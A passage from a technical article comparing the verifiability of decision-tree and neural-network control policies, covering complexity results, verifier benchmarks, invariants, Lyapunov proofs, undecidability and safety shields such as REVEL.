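The question in the first row is a yes-or-no version of robustness. For a tree, it can be answered in one pass from the leaves upwards. A leaf gets the number 0 if its output differs from the current one and infinity if it doesn't. Each test gets either the number from the branch that the current input follows or one more than the number from the other branch, whichever is smaller. This works because no path in these trees tests the same variable twice.

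All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for networks, but the third row shows that finding the shortest complete reason for a decision can be a hard search problem even for a small tree. Barceló and colleagues also found that shallow networks are easier to analyze than deep ones. For instance, they proved that the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, under an unproved assumption from complexity theory and a limit on the number of digits in the weights. These are all worst-case results, and they don't present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability, which usually depends on human readers.

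The results for trees also don't carry over to oblique trees with yes-or-no inputs. Checking each leaf of an oblique tree takes only a linear program when states are real-valued, but when inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, checking a path with several oblique tests takes an integer program. Deciding whether any input can follow such a path is NP-complete in general.

Ensembles, which add up the outputs of several trees, lose the advantage too. A 3-SAT formula can be encoded as an ensemble with one small tree per clause, which outputs 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. The formula has a solution exactly when the ensemble's total can reach the number of clauses. Each tree is easy to check alone, but ten trees with eight leaves each can together divide the state space into as many as 8¹⁰ regions, or about a billion. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies when explanations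 for ensembles can still be computed efficiently.

### What neural verifiers can handle now

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and verifiers have become much better at ordinary ones. At the 2026 competition, 13 tools competed on 3,373 queries in the main track, using machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

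The competition still includes the 45 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. They are prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs and chooses one of five advisories. One property to check is that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. PyRAT, which came third overall, took less than six seconds on each of the first 50 queries, not counting start-up time.

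In another benchmark, the network steers a taxiing aircraft and has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs. Researchers had approximated this network with a piecewise linear policy, and each query checks whether the network stays within a fixed margin of one of the policy's linear rules throughout that rule's region. Nine of the 13 tools answered all 60 queries correctly. If a verifier proves that the network stays within the margin, any bound on the rule's output in that region also holds for the network after the bound is widened by the margin.

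Some structured networks are also easy to verify. A two-level lattice network combines a list of linear functions in a fixed pattern, and specialised algorithms can use that pattern to verify the network quickly. Five general-purpose tools also solved all 32 queries on such networks, the largest of which have 67 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues also describe a benchmark of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

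The hardest queries involve image classifiers with thousands of inputs. On one benchmark, whose designers deliberately included queries that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve, the winner solved 38 of 60. On another, with 100 image classes, it solved 160 of 200. A controller with a handful of state variables as inputs is much closer to ACAS Xu than to these classifiers, but one that steers from camera images may not be.

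Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition's winner had one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Rounding is part of the difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while the network runs in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is for verifiers to produce proofs that another program could check. Such proofs are easier to obtain with the region-by-region method, because linear programming can supply a short certificate for each region that can be checked in exact arithmetic.

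### Comparisons between different solvers

Published timings typically compare a solver built for trees with one built for networks, so they reflect differences between the solvers as well as between the policies. In Bastani and colleagues' test, the tree needed only ordinary linear programming, a mature technology, while Reluplex was among the first verifiers of its kind. The times of 12 seconds to more than an hour are therefore poor evidence of how long it would take to check a network today.

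The choice of solver can greatly affect how long verification takes. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, trains tree ensembles to imitate neural policies and then verifies both. The method groups states and checks, for each possible move between groups, whether the policy can choose the action that makes it. These checks used the solver Veritas for the ensembles and Marabou for the networks. The ensembles were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify, and the policies were of similar quality.

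But Jain and colleagues also ran the same ensembles through two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and Gurobi, and Veritas was far faster than both on all but the smallest problems. The policies were identical, so the choice of solver alone can produce a very large gap in speed. Worst-case complexity can't explain the ensembles' lead over networks, because checking an ensemble is NP-complete too.

A fairer test would run the same solver on one policy in both forms, for example a small ReLU network and the tree translated from it. For the pole, both forms lead to the same three cases, and neither has an advantage worth measuring.

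This objection doesn't apply to the complexity results, because they don't depend on any particular solver. For a single tree over real-valued states, the number of leaves gives a limit on the work before the check begins. No comparable limit is known for networks in general, and a better solver cannot provide one unless NP-complete problems turn out to be easy. Bastani and colleagues' timings are consistent with this. The five checks of the tree took about the same time each, while the slowest check of the network took at least 300 times as long as the fastest.

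Single decisions by neural controllers the size of ACAS Xu can be checked in practice. The difference between one second and a few seconds rarely matters for one query, but it can matter when a safety proof requires a very large number of them. Jain and colleagues' method, for example, needs a separate query for every possible move between groups of states.

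## Proving that the controlled system stays safe over time

A safety proof has to follow the closed loop from one step to the next, so it needs a model of the dynamics as well as the policy. Checking each decision separately is not enough, because a policy can make the best available decision at every step and still let the pole fall. For example, at a lean of 1.9, the pole policy pushes as hard as the motor allows, but a steady disturbance of 0.1 brings the pole down.

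If the dynamics are piecewise linear, so is the closed loop, because substituting one linear formula into another gives a linear formula.

### A fixed number of steps

To ask about T steps, an engineer gives the solver a separate copy of the state for each moment and a constraint that links each copy to the next. For the pole, the constraint has three cases joined by "or":

- xₜ < −1 and xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ + 1 + wₜ
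- −1 ≤ xₜ ≤ 1 and xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + wₜ
- xₜ > 1 and xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ − 1 + wₜ

The query also requires that the first copy is a starting state and that at least one copy is unsafe. Any values that satisfy the query describe a failing run step by step. If no such values exist, every run is safe for T steps.

Bastani and colleagues checked a tree this way on a simplified version of Pong, because they had no model of the dynamics of Atari Pong. A wall replaces the opponent, and the player slides a paddle along the bottom of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity, two numbers each, and the paddle's position. The ball bounces without losing speed, so the dynamics are piecewise linear.

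The ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so a trip down the screen and back takes at most 40 steps. The property to verify was that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. If this holds, the same argument applies again from the ball's new position, so a formula covering 40 steps can prove that the player never loses, however long the game lasts.

The formula printed in the paper has one statement per region, of the form "if the state is in region i, the next state is βᵢ · s", and joins these statements with "or". It should join them with "and". An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so with two or more regions the printed formula allows any next state. This error would have caused false alarms but not false proofs, so it is probably only a misprint.

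The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this either by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 or by adding a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the states where the tree had gone wrong. After each repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and every check took under five seconds. Lengthening the paddle makes the game easier without changing the policy, so only the new test fixes the policy for the original game.

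They also checked a three-node tree that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Z3 took 1.5 seconds, but the proof uses a linear approximation of the true dynamics and covers only ten steps, or 0.2 seconds at this benchmark's usual step of 0.02 seconds.

Proofs over more steps are harder because the cases multiply with each step. With k regions, a run of T steps can pass through up to kᵀ sequences of regions, which for ten steps of the pole is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Most of these can't happen. A pole in the middle region leans at most 0.6 at the next step, so it stays in the middle. A pole in the right-hand region leans more than 0.4 at the next step, so it stays on the right or moves to the middle. That leaves 21 sequences, of which ten start on the right, ten start on the left and one starts in the middle. The Pong tree has 16 leaves, so 40 steps allow about 10⁴⁸ sequences of leaves, even before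 counting bounces. Z3 could finish in seconds only because it ruled out nearly all of them in bulk, which isn't guaranteed for another system.

One way to limit the growth is to split a long run into short stretches. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* compares a single query for the whole run with a method that computes the reachable set a few steps at a time. Each query in the second method includes only a few copies of the policy. But each computed set is somewhat too large, and the excess carries over into the next stretch, so the method may fail to prove a true property.

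We can also move sets of states forward without an SMT solver. Suppose the pole starts with a lean between 1.2 and 1.6. After one step, the lean is between 0.7 and 1.5. This interval crosses the border at 1, so we split it there, apply each region's formula to the part in that region and combine the results.

| Step | Smallest lean | Largest lean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
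| 2 | 0.25 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 1.125 |
| 4 | −0.088 | 0.788 |

By step 4, every possible lean is in the middle region. *VESPA* (2026) applies the same idea to axis-aligned trees, with boxes in place of intervals. A test on one variable cuts a box into two smaller boxes, so the splitting introduces no error. The parts of the pole's one-dimensional interval also join up again exactly, but pieces in several dimensions usually don't, so a verifier must either keep them all or enclose them in a larger set.

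### Motion between decisions

A real system keeps moving between decisions. A drone can leave its safe corridor and return before the next decision, and a proof that covers only the moments of decision would miss this. To cover the time in between, verifiers can use a hybrid automaton, which models both continuous motion and discrete switches.

Tian and colleagues model the controlled system as a hybrid automaton when the policy has one linear rule per box of a grid. In their four-box example, the equations of motion are ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³ and ẋ₂ = u, where a dot means a rate of change. The action u stays fixed until the automaton's clock reaches 0.2. Then one of four switches fires, depending on which box contains the state. The switch sets u by that box's linear rule and restarts the clock. They prove that the automaton has the same runs as the original system and policy. Flow*, an existing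 tool for hybrid automata, then encloses the reachable states, approximating the curved motion but not the policy.

Tools for neural policies usually approximate the network as well, and the two errors build up together. Tian and colleagues compared their method with two such tools, Polar and Verisig 2.0. The table gives times in seconds on one processor core for some of their 26 cases.

| Task and network | Piecewise linear | Polar | Verisig 2.0 |
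|---|---|---|---|
| B5, tanh, 4 layers of 200 | 3.29 | 157 | 1,443 |
| B1, tanh, 3 layers of 100 | 2.28 | 125 | 413 |
| B1, ReLU, 2 layers of 20 | 2.11 | 3 | not applicable |
| Cart-pole, tanh, 3 layers of 64 | 151 | failed | failed |
| Quadrotor, tanh, 3 layers of 64 | 1,054 | failed | failed |

The paper's headline speedup of 438 times comes from the first row. The largest speedup over Polar was 55 times, and only 1.4 times for the small ReLU network. The piecewise linear method verified all 26 cases, Polar 20 and Verisig 9. However, the tools checked different policies. The network in the piecewise linear method only generates the rules, so its size hardly affects the checking time, while the other tools had to analyse an ordinary network trained to the same reward threshold. The comparison therefore supports training a policy in a form that is easy to verify, but it doesn't show that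 a given neural policy becomes 438 times easier to verify.

On the twelve-variable quadrotor, the neural tools completed two steps in two hours, while the piecewise linear method completed 15. But the quadrotor policy is a single linear rule, so the verifier never had to split a set at a border. The cart-pole policy, with 16 boxes and four state variables, is a better test of switching between rules.

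Trees with constant actions need a different method, because two nearby states can get opposite actions. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) repeat two steps. They enclose all the motion during one decision period, using polynomials with an added error interval, then pass the set of final states down the tree, splitting it wherever a test divides it. With ℓ leaves and k periods, there can be up to ℓᵏ sets.

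Their tree for the cart-pole, printed in Schilling and colleagues' slides, is short enough to read at a glance:

```
if θ <= -0.014:       u = -1
else if ω <= -0.201:  u = -1
else:                 u = 1
```

θ is the pole's angle and ω is its rate of change. The method proved that this tree keeps the pole up forever. It also verified a 177-node tree that steers a quadrotor with six state variables along a corridor. The paper gives the time for that proof as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. An earlier proof for the neural policy that the tree imitates had to split the starting set into 16 parts, each taking between 10 and 59 minutes. Again, the two proofs used different tools as well as different policies.

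Schilling and colleagues found that the difficulty of verifying a tree depends less on its size than on how often the reachable states straddle a border between leaves with different actions. A large tree can therefore be easy to verify if this rarely happens. They could not verify a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down, although they describe this attempt as preliminary.

### Invariants and unlimited time

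A proof for a thousand steps doesn't cover the next one. An invariant does, because it is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves, and checking it takes only a single step. For the pole, the interval from −1.8 to 1.8 is an invariant. The largest next lean from each region, with w = 0.1, is:

| Region | Largest next lean |
|---|---|
| x from −1.8 to −1 | −1.5 + 1 + 0.1 = −0.4 |
| x from −1 to 1 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |
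| x from 1 to 1.8 | 2.7 − 1 + 0.1 = 1.8 |

The lean never exceeds 1.8, and by symmetry it never drops below −1.8. Solving three small linear programs therefore proves safety for any number of steps and any allowed disturbance.

The policy cannot protect a larger symmetric interval. From a lean c greater than 1.8, a disturbance of 0.1 makes the next lean 1.5c − 0.9, which is more than c. If the disturbance persists, the excess over 1.8 grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step. The policy is already pushing as hard as the motor allows, so no other policy could protect a larger symmetric interval either.

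Finding an invariant is harder than checking one. In their cart-pole proof, Schilling and colleagues found one by propagating sets of states forward in time until an iteration added no new states. All later states must then lie in the sets already computed, so the union of those sets is an invariant. The same kind of set can also be used while the system is running to determine when a backup controller should take over.

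### Functions that fall along every run

An invariant can prove that the pole won't fall, but not that it will come upright. A Lyapunov function can prove that it will. This function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and its value decreases at every step.

For the pole without a disturbance, V(x) = x² works between −2 and 2. If the lean x is between −1 and 1, each step halves it, so x² falls to a quarter of its value. If x is between 1 and 2, the next lean is 1.5x − 1, which is positive but smaller than x, so x² falls again. The same argument covers negative leans by symmetry. It doesn't extend to x = 2, where the lean stays the same and the motor can no longer bring the pole back.

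With a disturbance, x² falls only when |x| is between 0.2 and 1.8. Closer to upright, a push of 0.1 can outweigh the correction. A pole that starts strictly inside the larger interval therefore approaches the band from −0.2 to 0.2 but may not settle at zero.

For systems with several state variables, a common candidate is the quadratic function V(s) = sᵀPs, where P is a matrix. If the dynamics are polynomial, a sum-of-squares program can find P and check it. The program proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

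Bastani and colleagues tried this on the cart-pole. Their earlier tree and its neural teacher both earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable, because the reward required only that the pole not fall. They trained a new three-node tree, with linear rules in its two leaves, from a teacher based on LQR. The sum-of-squares program took 3.9 seconds and certified a region containing every state with all four variables within 0.03 of zero. A search that checked small cells of the state space one by one took over ten minutes to cover a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume.

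### Why one leaf is not enough

The method behind that result uses only the leaf that contains the target. It treats that leaf's linear rule as if it applied everywhere, finds a region from which the rule reaches the target, and keeps the part of that region inside the leaf. For the pole without a disturbance, the middle rule gives x' = 0.5x, which converges from any lean. The method therefore certifies [−1, 1], which is correct but only half of the true range.

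In higher dimensions, the step can certify states from which the system fails. Take a cart with position p, velocity v and acceleration u, and a tree with a single test:

```
if p <= 1:  u = -p - v
else:       u = 1
```

The first rule, applied everywhere, brings the cart to rest at the origin from any start, so the method would certify every state with p ≤ 1. But a cart that starts at p = 0.9 with v = 2 decelerates at no more than 3 in the first leaf, so it needs at least 0.67 units of distance to stop. The border is only 0.1 away, so the cart crosses it. The second rule then accelerates the cart to the right, and it never comes back.

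With two state variables, a run can leave the leaf on its way to the target. This can't happen with one variable in continuous time, because a state that moves steadily towards zero can't leave an interval around zero. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) gives a sound rule, which requires the certified set to be a level set of V (all states where V is below some number c) inside the region where V is known to fall. A run that starts in this set can't leave it, because V would have to rise.

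For the cart, the function V = 1.5p² + pv + v² falls at the rate p² + v² under the first rule. The smallest value of V on the border p = 1 is 1.25, at v = −0.5. The states with V below 1.25 therefore form an ellipse around the origin that lies inside the leaf, and every run that starts in this ellipse reaches the target. V is about 7 at the failing start, so the corrected rule excludes that start.

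The region that Bastani and colleagues published may still be correct, depending on whether their level set fits inside the leaf. They don't report where the tree's test lies, but they recommend training trees that branch far from the target, which makes the level set more likely to fit.

### A different function in each region

A single quadratic function may fail to prove stability even when the closed loop is stable. Suppose the state is a single number x, and the next state is −2x if x is positive and −0.25x otherwise. Starting from 1, the state moves to −2, 0.5, −1 and then 0.25, halving every two steps. But x² rises from 1 to 4 on the first step, and every quadratic candidate in one variable is a multiple of x², so none of them decreases at every step.

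A piecewise quadratic function solves the problem by using a different formula on each side:

V(x) = 8x² if x is positive, and x² otherwise

Along the same run, V takes the values 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. V now decreases at the jump to −2 because the left side has a smaller weight.

In general, each region i gets its own quadratic function Vᵢ. A proof must show that Vᵢ is positive in its region and that Vⱼ at the next state is less than Vᵢ at the current one, for every pair of regions (i, j) where the system can step from i to j. With k regions, there are up to k² such pairs. Semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming to matrices, can search for all the functions at once. Using a separate function for each region makes the search more flexible, but it can still miss a proof that needs functions more complicated than quadratics.

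*Automatic Synthesis of Piecewise Linear Quadratic Invariants for Programs* (2014) tested a related method on about 1,000 random systems with at most four regions and four state variables. The method automatically proved that about 300 of them stay bounded. The generator favoured stable systems, but some of the other 700 may have been unbounded, so the success rate on stable systems may be higher than 30%.

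### Systems that no algorithm can settle

No improvement to these methods will make them work every time. In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every rational matrix A, whether the system x' = sat(Ax) is globally asymptotically stable, meaning that all runs converge to the origin and runs that start near it stay near it. Here sat cuts off each component at −1 and 1, as it does in the pole policy u = −sat(x).

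The reason is that a piecewise linear map can run a computer program. *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 2000) proves a version of this for two-dimensional maps with jumps. The proof encodes a machine with two counters, which can run any program. One coordinate of the state stores a counter with value n as a number from 1 − 1/2ⁿ up to 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Adding one to the counter halves the distance to 1, subtracting one doubles it, and testing for zero means checking whether the number is below ½. The other coordinate stores the second counter in the same way in its fractional part, and its whole-number part records the machine's current instruction.

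Each of these operations is linear within a region, so one step of the map carries out one instruction. When the machine halts, the state goes to the origin. All runs therefore converge if and only if the machine halts from every configuration, which no algorithm can decide in general.

In one dimension, continuous piecewise linear maps have a simple test: for every positive x, the next two states must both be smaller than x, and for every negative x, both must be larger. The map for which x² failed passes this test. In three dimensions, however, the 1999 paper proves that the problem is undecidable even for continuous maps.

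If a system of the form x' = sat(Ax) is stable, its stability can at least always be confirmed. Blondel and colleagues give a procedure that first checks the eigenvalues of A, which determine stability near the origin. It then computes where the box of states with every component between −1 and 1 ends up after one step, two steps and so on. It halts when the result lies strictly inside the box, since no state reaches the cut-off after that. The procedure halts for every stable system and runs forever for the others. Its running time on stable systems has no computable bound, because such a bound would turn the procedure into an algorithm that decides stability, and none exists.

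Researchers have since proved the same limit for several kinds of controller. Korda's *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) proves it for linear systems with ReLU controllers. Löfberg's *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) proves it for MPC of linear systems, even when the controller plans only one step ahead. The limit also applies to questions about reaching a particular set. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves this for ReLU networks with three inputs and outputs, and Schilling and colleagues prove it for axis-aligned trees with constant actions, even when the action alone determines how the state changes.

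Trees thus lose their worst-case advantage over networks once time is unlimited. Schilling and colleagues proved that the problem for trees is PSPACE-complete even for a fixed number of steps, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. In a closed loop, a few simple regions can produce complicated behaviour because the system passes through them repeatedly. These results concern algorithms that must answer correctly for every system. They don't rule out proving that a particular system, such as the pole, stays safe.

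### Neural controllers in the closed loop

Some neural controllers have also been proved safe for unlimited time. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units to choose between two actions. Their verifier moves flat-sided sets of states forward in time until the sets stop growing. It finds the bounds of each set by mixed-integer linear programming, using an integer variable to indicate whether each ReLU is on.

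Whether the proof succeeds can depend on the kind of set used. In Bacci and colleagues' cruise-control task, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. A box around the possible states limits each car's position separately, so it includes states in which the cars have crashed. An octagon also tracks the distance between them, but both cars keep moving down the road, so the sets never stop changing. Bacci and colleagues designed a set that tracks the distance and ignores the absolute position, which gave an invariant. The table gives the number of networks that the method proved safe within five minutes and the average time for the successful proofs.

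| System | Proved safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Cruise control | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control with sensor errors | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

Bacci and colleagues could prove only a few cruise-control networks safe when the sensors have errors. This doesn't support their conclusion that only those few remain safe, because a proof may fail due to an overestimate or the time limit even when the network is safe.

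Their cart-pole proofs are stronger than the three-node tree's in one respect, because they cover unlimited time and the full nonlinear equations, while the tree's proof covers ten steps of a linear approximation. The later tree proof by Schilling and colleagues also covers unlimited time, and it includes the motion between decisions. Progress in verification methods has therefore mattered at least as much as the form of the policy.

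Proofs that a neural controller converges have also become more common. The controller and the Lyapunov function can both be networks, as in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to check such a pair with the verifier that won the 2026 competition. The verifier accepts only boxes as input, so the certified set is the part of a level set that lies inside a chosen box. A valid proof must also show that no run leaves through the side of the box.

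Close to the target, V and its rate of fall both approach zero, so a solver that tolerates small errors can't confirm that V is still falling. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that some earlier certificates leave out a neighbourhood of the target for this reason, and presents a method that covers it. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses two checks for a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. The solver dReal checks the Lyapunov conditions on the wider domain. Near the target, the eigenvalues of the linearised closed loop all have negative real parts, the largest about −7.5, which proves convergence there.

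There are now ways to verify the stability of neural policies without enumeration, although Bastani and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of none. A short piecewise linear program still provides an exact, explicit list of cases, so a verifier does not need to approximate the policy. How much time this saves depends on the system and the tool.

### What the proof assumes about the system

These proofs all hold only for the model of the dynamics, so Bacci et al. call a verified agent safe "w.r.t. a model". Some proofs don't even cover the whole model. Bastani et al. replaced the cart-pole equations with a linear formula in one proof and a degree-5 polynomial in the other, and neither proof bounds the approximation error. Tian et al., Schilling et al. and Bacci et al. instead enclose the nonlinear motion, so their results hold for the equations as written.

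The equations may themselves be approximate. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the task is to certify that a neural controller stabilises a quadrotor moving in a plane. The benchmark's designers replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that the verifier only has to handle ReLUs. A certificate therefore applies to that network, and extending it to the quadrotor would require a proven bound on the difference between the two.

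The pole is sensitive to small errors of this kind. Suppose its lean actually grows by a factor of 1.6 per step instead of 1.5. From a lean of 1.8 with a disturbance of 0.1, the next lean is 1.6 × 1.8 − 1 + 0.1 = 1.98, which is outside the supposed invariant. The largest symmetric invariant shrinks from [−1.8, 1.8] to [−1.5, 1.5], so an error of less than 7% in the growth factor removes a sixth of the safe range.

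An engineer who knows only that the factor is between 1.4 and 1.6 can still prove that [−1.5, 1.5] is an invariant. Within that interval, an error of 0.1 in the factor changes the next lean by at most 0.15, so repeating the original proof with disturbances of up to 0.25 instead of 0.1 is enough. The engineer has to check by measurement that the true factor is between 1.4 and 1.6.

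## Piecewise linear backup controllers for neural policies

An invariant can also protect a policy that nobody has verified. A neural network controls the system, and a simple verified policy stands by as a backup, which researchers call a shield. At every step, the controller applies this rule:

```
if every possible next state lies in the invariant:  use the network's action
else:                                                use the shield's action
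```

For the pole, the three-region policy can be the shield, with the interval from −1.8 to 1.8 as its invariant. If the lean is 1.5 and the network outputs u = 0, the next lean would be between 2.15 and 2.35, which is outside the interval. The controller therefore uses the shield's push of −1 instead, and the next lean is between 1.15 and 1.35. If the lean is 0.5 and the network outputs u = 0.5, it pushes the pole the wrong way, but the next lean is still between 1.15 and 1.35. This is inside the interval, so the controller uses the network's action.

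If the pole starts inside the interval, it stays there, because the shield lets the network's action through only when that action keeps the lean inside. Otherwise the shield substitutes its own action, which always keeps the lean inside. This holds for any network, whatever its size, even one that is badly trained or still learning.

The check allows the network fewer pushes near the edge. At a lean of x, a push u passes if it lies between −1.7 − 1.5x and 1.7 − 1.5x. Within 0.46 of upright, every push the motor can make passes. At a lean of 1.5, only pushes from −1 to −0.55 pass, and at 1.8 only −1 does.

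### Building a shield from a trained network

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, train a network first and then derive the shield from it. The designer chooses the form of the rule, such as u = θ₁η + θ₂ω for a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω. A random search sets the weights θ₁ and θ₂ by shifting them slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, simulating both versions, and moving towards the better one. A version scores higher the closer its actions are to the network's, and loses a large fixed amount for every unsafe state. For the pendulum, the search gave u = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

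A solver then looks for an invariant of the form E(s) ≤ 0, where E is a polynomial, usually of degree 4. When it finds none, the rule may still be safe, so there may be no failing run to learn from. The search therefore uses uncovered starting states as its counterexamples:

1. Pick a starting state that no invariant covers yet.
2. Fit a rule for the starting states around it and look for an invariant.
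3. If there is none, halve the size of this neighbourhood and try again.
4. Otherwise, store the rule with its invariant and go back to step 1, until the invariants cover every starting state.

One example is an oscillator with position x and velocity y. The first rule was 0.39x − 1.41y, but its invariant did not contain the starting state (2.249, 2). A second rule, 0.88x − 2.34y, covered the remaining starting states. The finished program tests the first invariant, then the second, and applies the matching rule. The rules are linear, but their regions have curved borders, so the policy is not strictly piecewise linear.

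The loop is not guaranteed to finish, but it did on all 15 benchmarks, which have 2 to 18 state variables. Zhu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps each on every benchmark. On seven benchmarks the network never failed and the shield never acted. On the other eight the network failed between 8 and 371 times, and the shield prevented every failure. The table shows five of those eight. The last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settled.

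| Benchmark | Linear rules | Failures without shield | Shield actions | Extra running time | Network with shield | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving | 1 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 1 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

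Each benchmark involved five million decisions, so the shield made fewer than 0.04% of them on the cart-pole and 1.9% on the filtered oscillator. The extra running time ranged from 2% to 21%, although the figure in the paper's introduction is "less than a few percent". The program alone took longer to settle than the shielded network on all 15 benchmarks, which is the argument for keeping the network.

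Eleven of the 15 programs have only one linear rule. The pole example shows why one can be enough. The rule u = −x/1.8 stays within the motor's limit for every lean up to 1.8, and it keeps the pole within the same interval as the three-region policy. It balances the pole badly, since a steady disturbance of 0.1 brings the lean to the edge, at 1.8. But the network does the balancing, so the shield doesn't have to do it well.

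A more flexible invariant can reduce interventions but also increase running time. In a separate test on the self-driving task, raising the degree of E from 4 to 8 cut interventions by only 4%, while the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%.

A shield is also quicker to replace than a network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, the old network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. A new shield took under ten minutes to build and prevented all these failures. Networks of that size took at least 25 minutes to train.

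### Updating the shield during training

A shield built after training comes too late for a robot that learns in the real world, because the network has already tried its dangerous actions. Earlier methods put a fixed shield in front of the learner, but a shield that suits a beginner may hold back a network that has improved. REVEL, the system for which Anderson and colleagues designed their if-then-else lists, updates both. Its combined policy is

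h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise

where f is the network, g is the piecewise linear shield and φ is the shield's invariant. P#(s, a) is the set of all next states that a worst-case model allows after action a. The designer writes the first shield by hand, with a proof. Training then repeats three steps, adapted from PROPEL:

1. Lift: train the network to imitate the shield, so that f starts as a copy of g.
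2. Update: improve f by ordinary reinforcement learning. The shield and its invariant stay fixed, so every version of the combined policy is safe and nobody has to verify the network.
3. Project: fit a new piecewise linear shield to the combined policy, and prove it safe.

The projection step adds regions one at a time. It picks a region of the current shield, cuts it in two with a plane, and fits a safe linear rule on each side. If the new list of regions and rules imitates the combined policy better than the best list so far, it replaces that list. After a fixed number of attempts, the best list becomes the next shield.

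Each rule must stay safe while it learns to imitate. Anderson and colleagues treat a rule's weights as a point in space and look for a box around that point in which every rule is safe. They start with a box larger than one training step, search it for unsafe rules and cut them out until a verifier can prove the whole box safe. If the next training step lands outside the box, they move the weights to the nearest point inside it. Then they compute a new box.

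Suppose the middle rule of the pole policy has the general form u = −kx + d, and the outer rules stay fixed. Every rule with k from 0 to 0.8 and d from −0.2 to 0.2 respects the motor's limit and keeps the next lean within 1.8, so this box of rules is safe. If the current rule has k = 0.5 and d = 0, and a training step would take it to k = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the step has to stop at the edge of the box, where k = 0.8. But the box with k from 0.3 to 0.9 and d from −0.1 to 0.1 is also safe and contains this new rule, so the next step can reach k = 0.9. The verifier therefore only has to cover a narrow strip of rules along the path of training, not the whole set of safe rules.

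Anderson and colleagues also bound how far REVEL's shields fall short, on average, of the best possible piecewise linear policy. The bound equals PROPEL's plus a term that grows with how often the shield takes over. When it does, the action doesn't depend on the network, so the network learns nothing from the result. Further training doesn't remove this term unless the shield acts less often. The proof makes the same convexity assumption as PROPEL's.

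### How REVEL performed

The ten benchmarks include driving under a speed limit, steering a robot around an obstacle and following another car. Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with a fixed shield and with two unshielded learning algorithms. The first, DDPG, is a standard deep reinforcement learning method, used here with a penalty for unsafe states. The second, constrained policy optimization (CPO), is designed to keep the expected number of violations below a limit.

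REVEL's performance was competitive with or better than DDPG's on seven of the ten tasks. It beat CPO on four and was slightly worse on two. It also beat the fixed shield on four, two of them by a wide margin, so updating the shield helped. DDPG and CPO each broke the safety rule during training on eight tasks. The table gives their average violations per run for some of the tasks, and the time REVEL spent on each part of its training.

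| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL, network | REVEL, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 962 s | 12,793 s |
| Noisy road in two dimensions | 107 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s |
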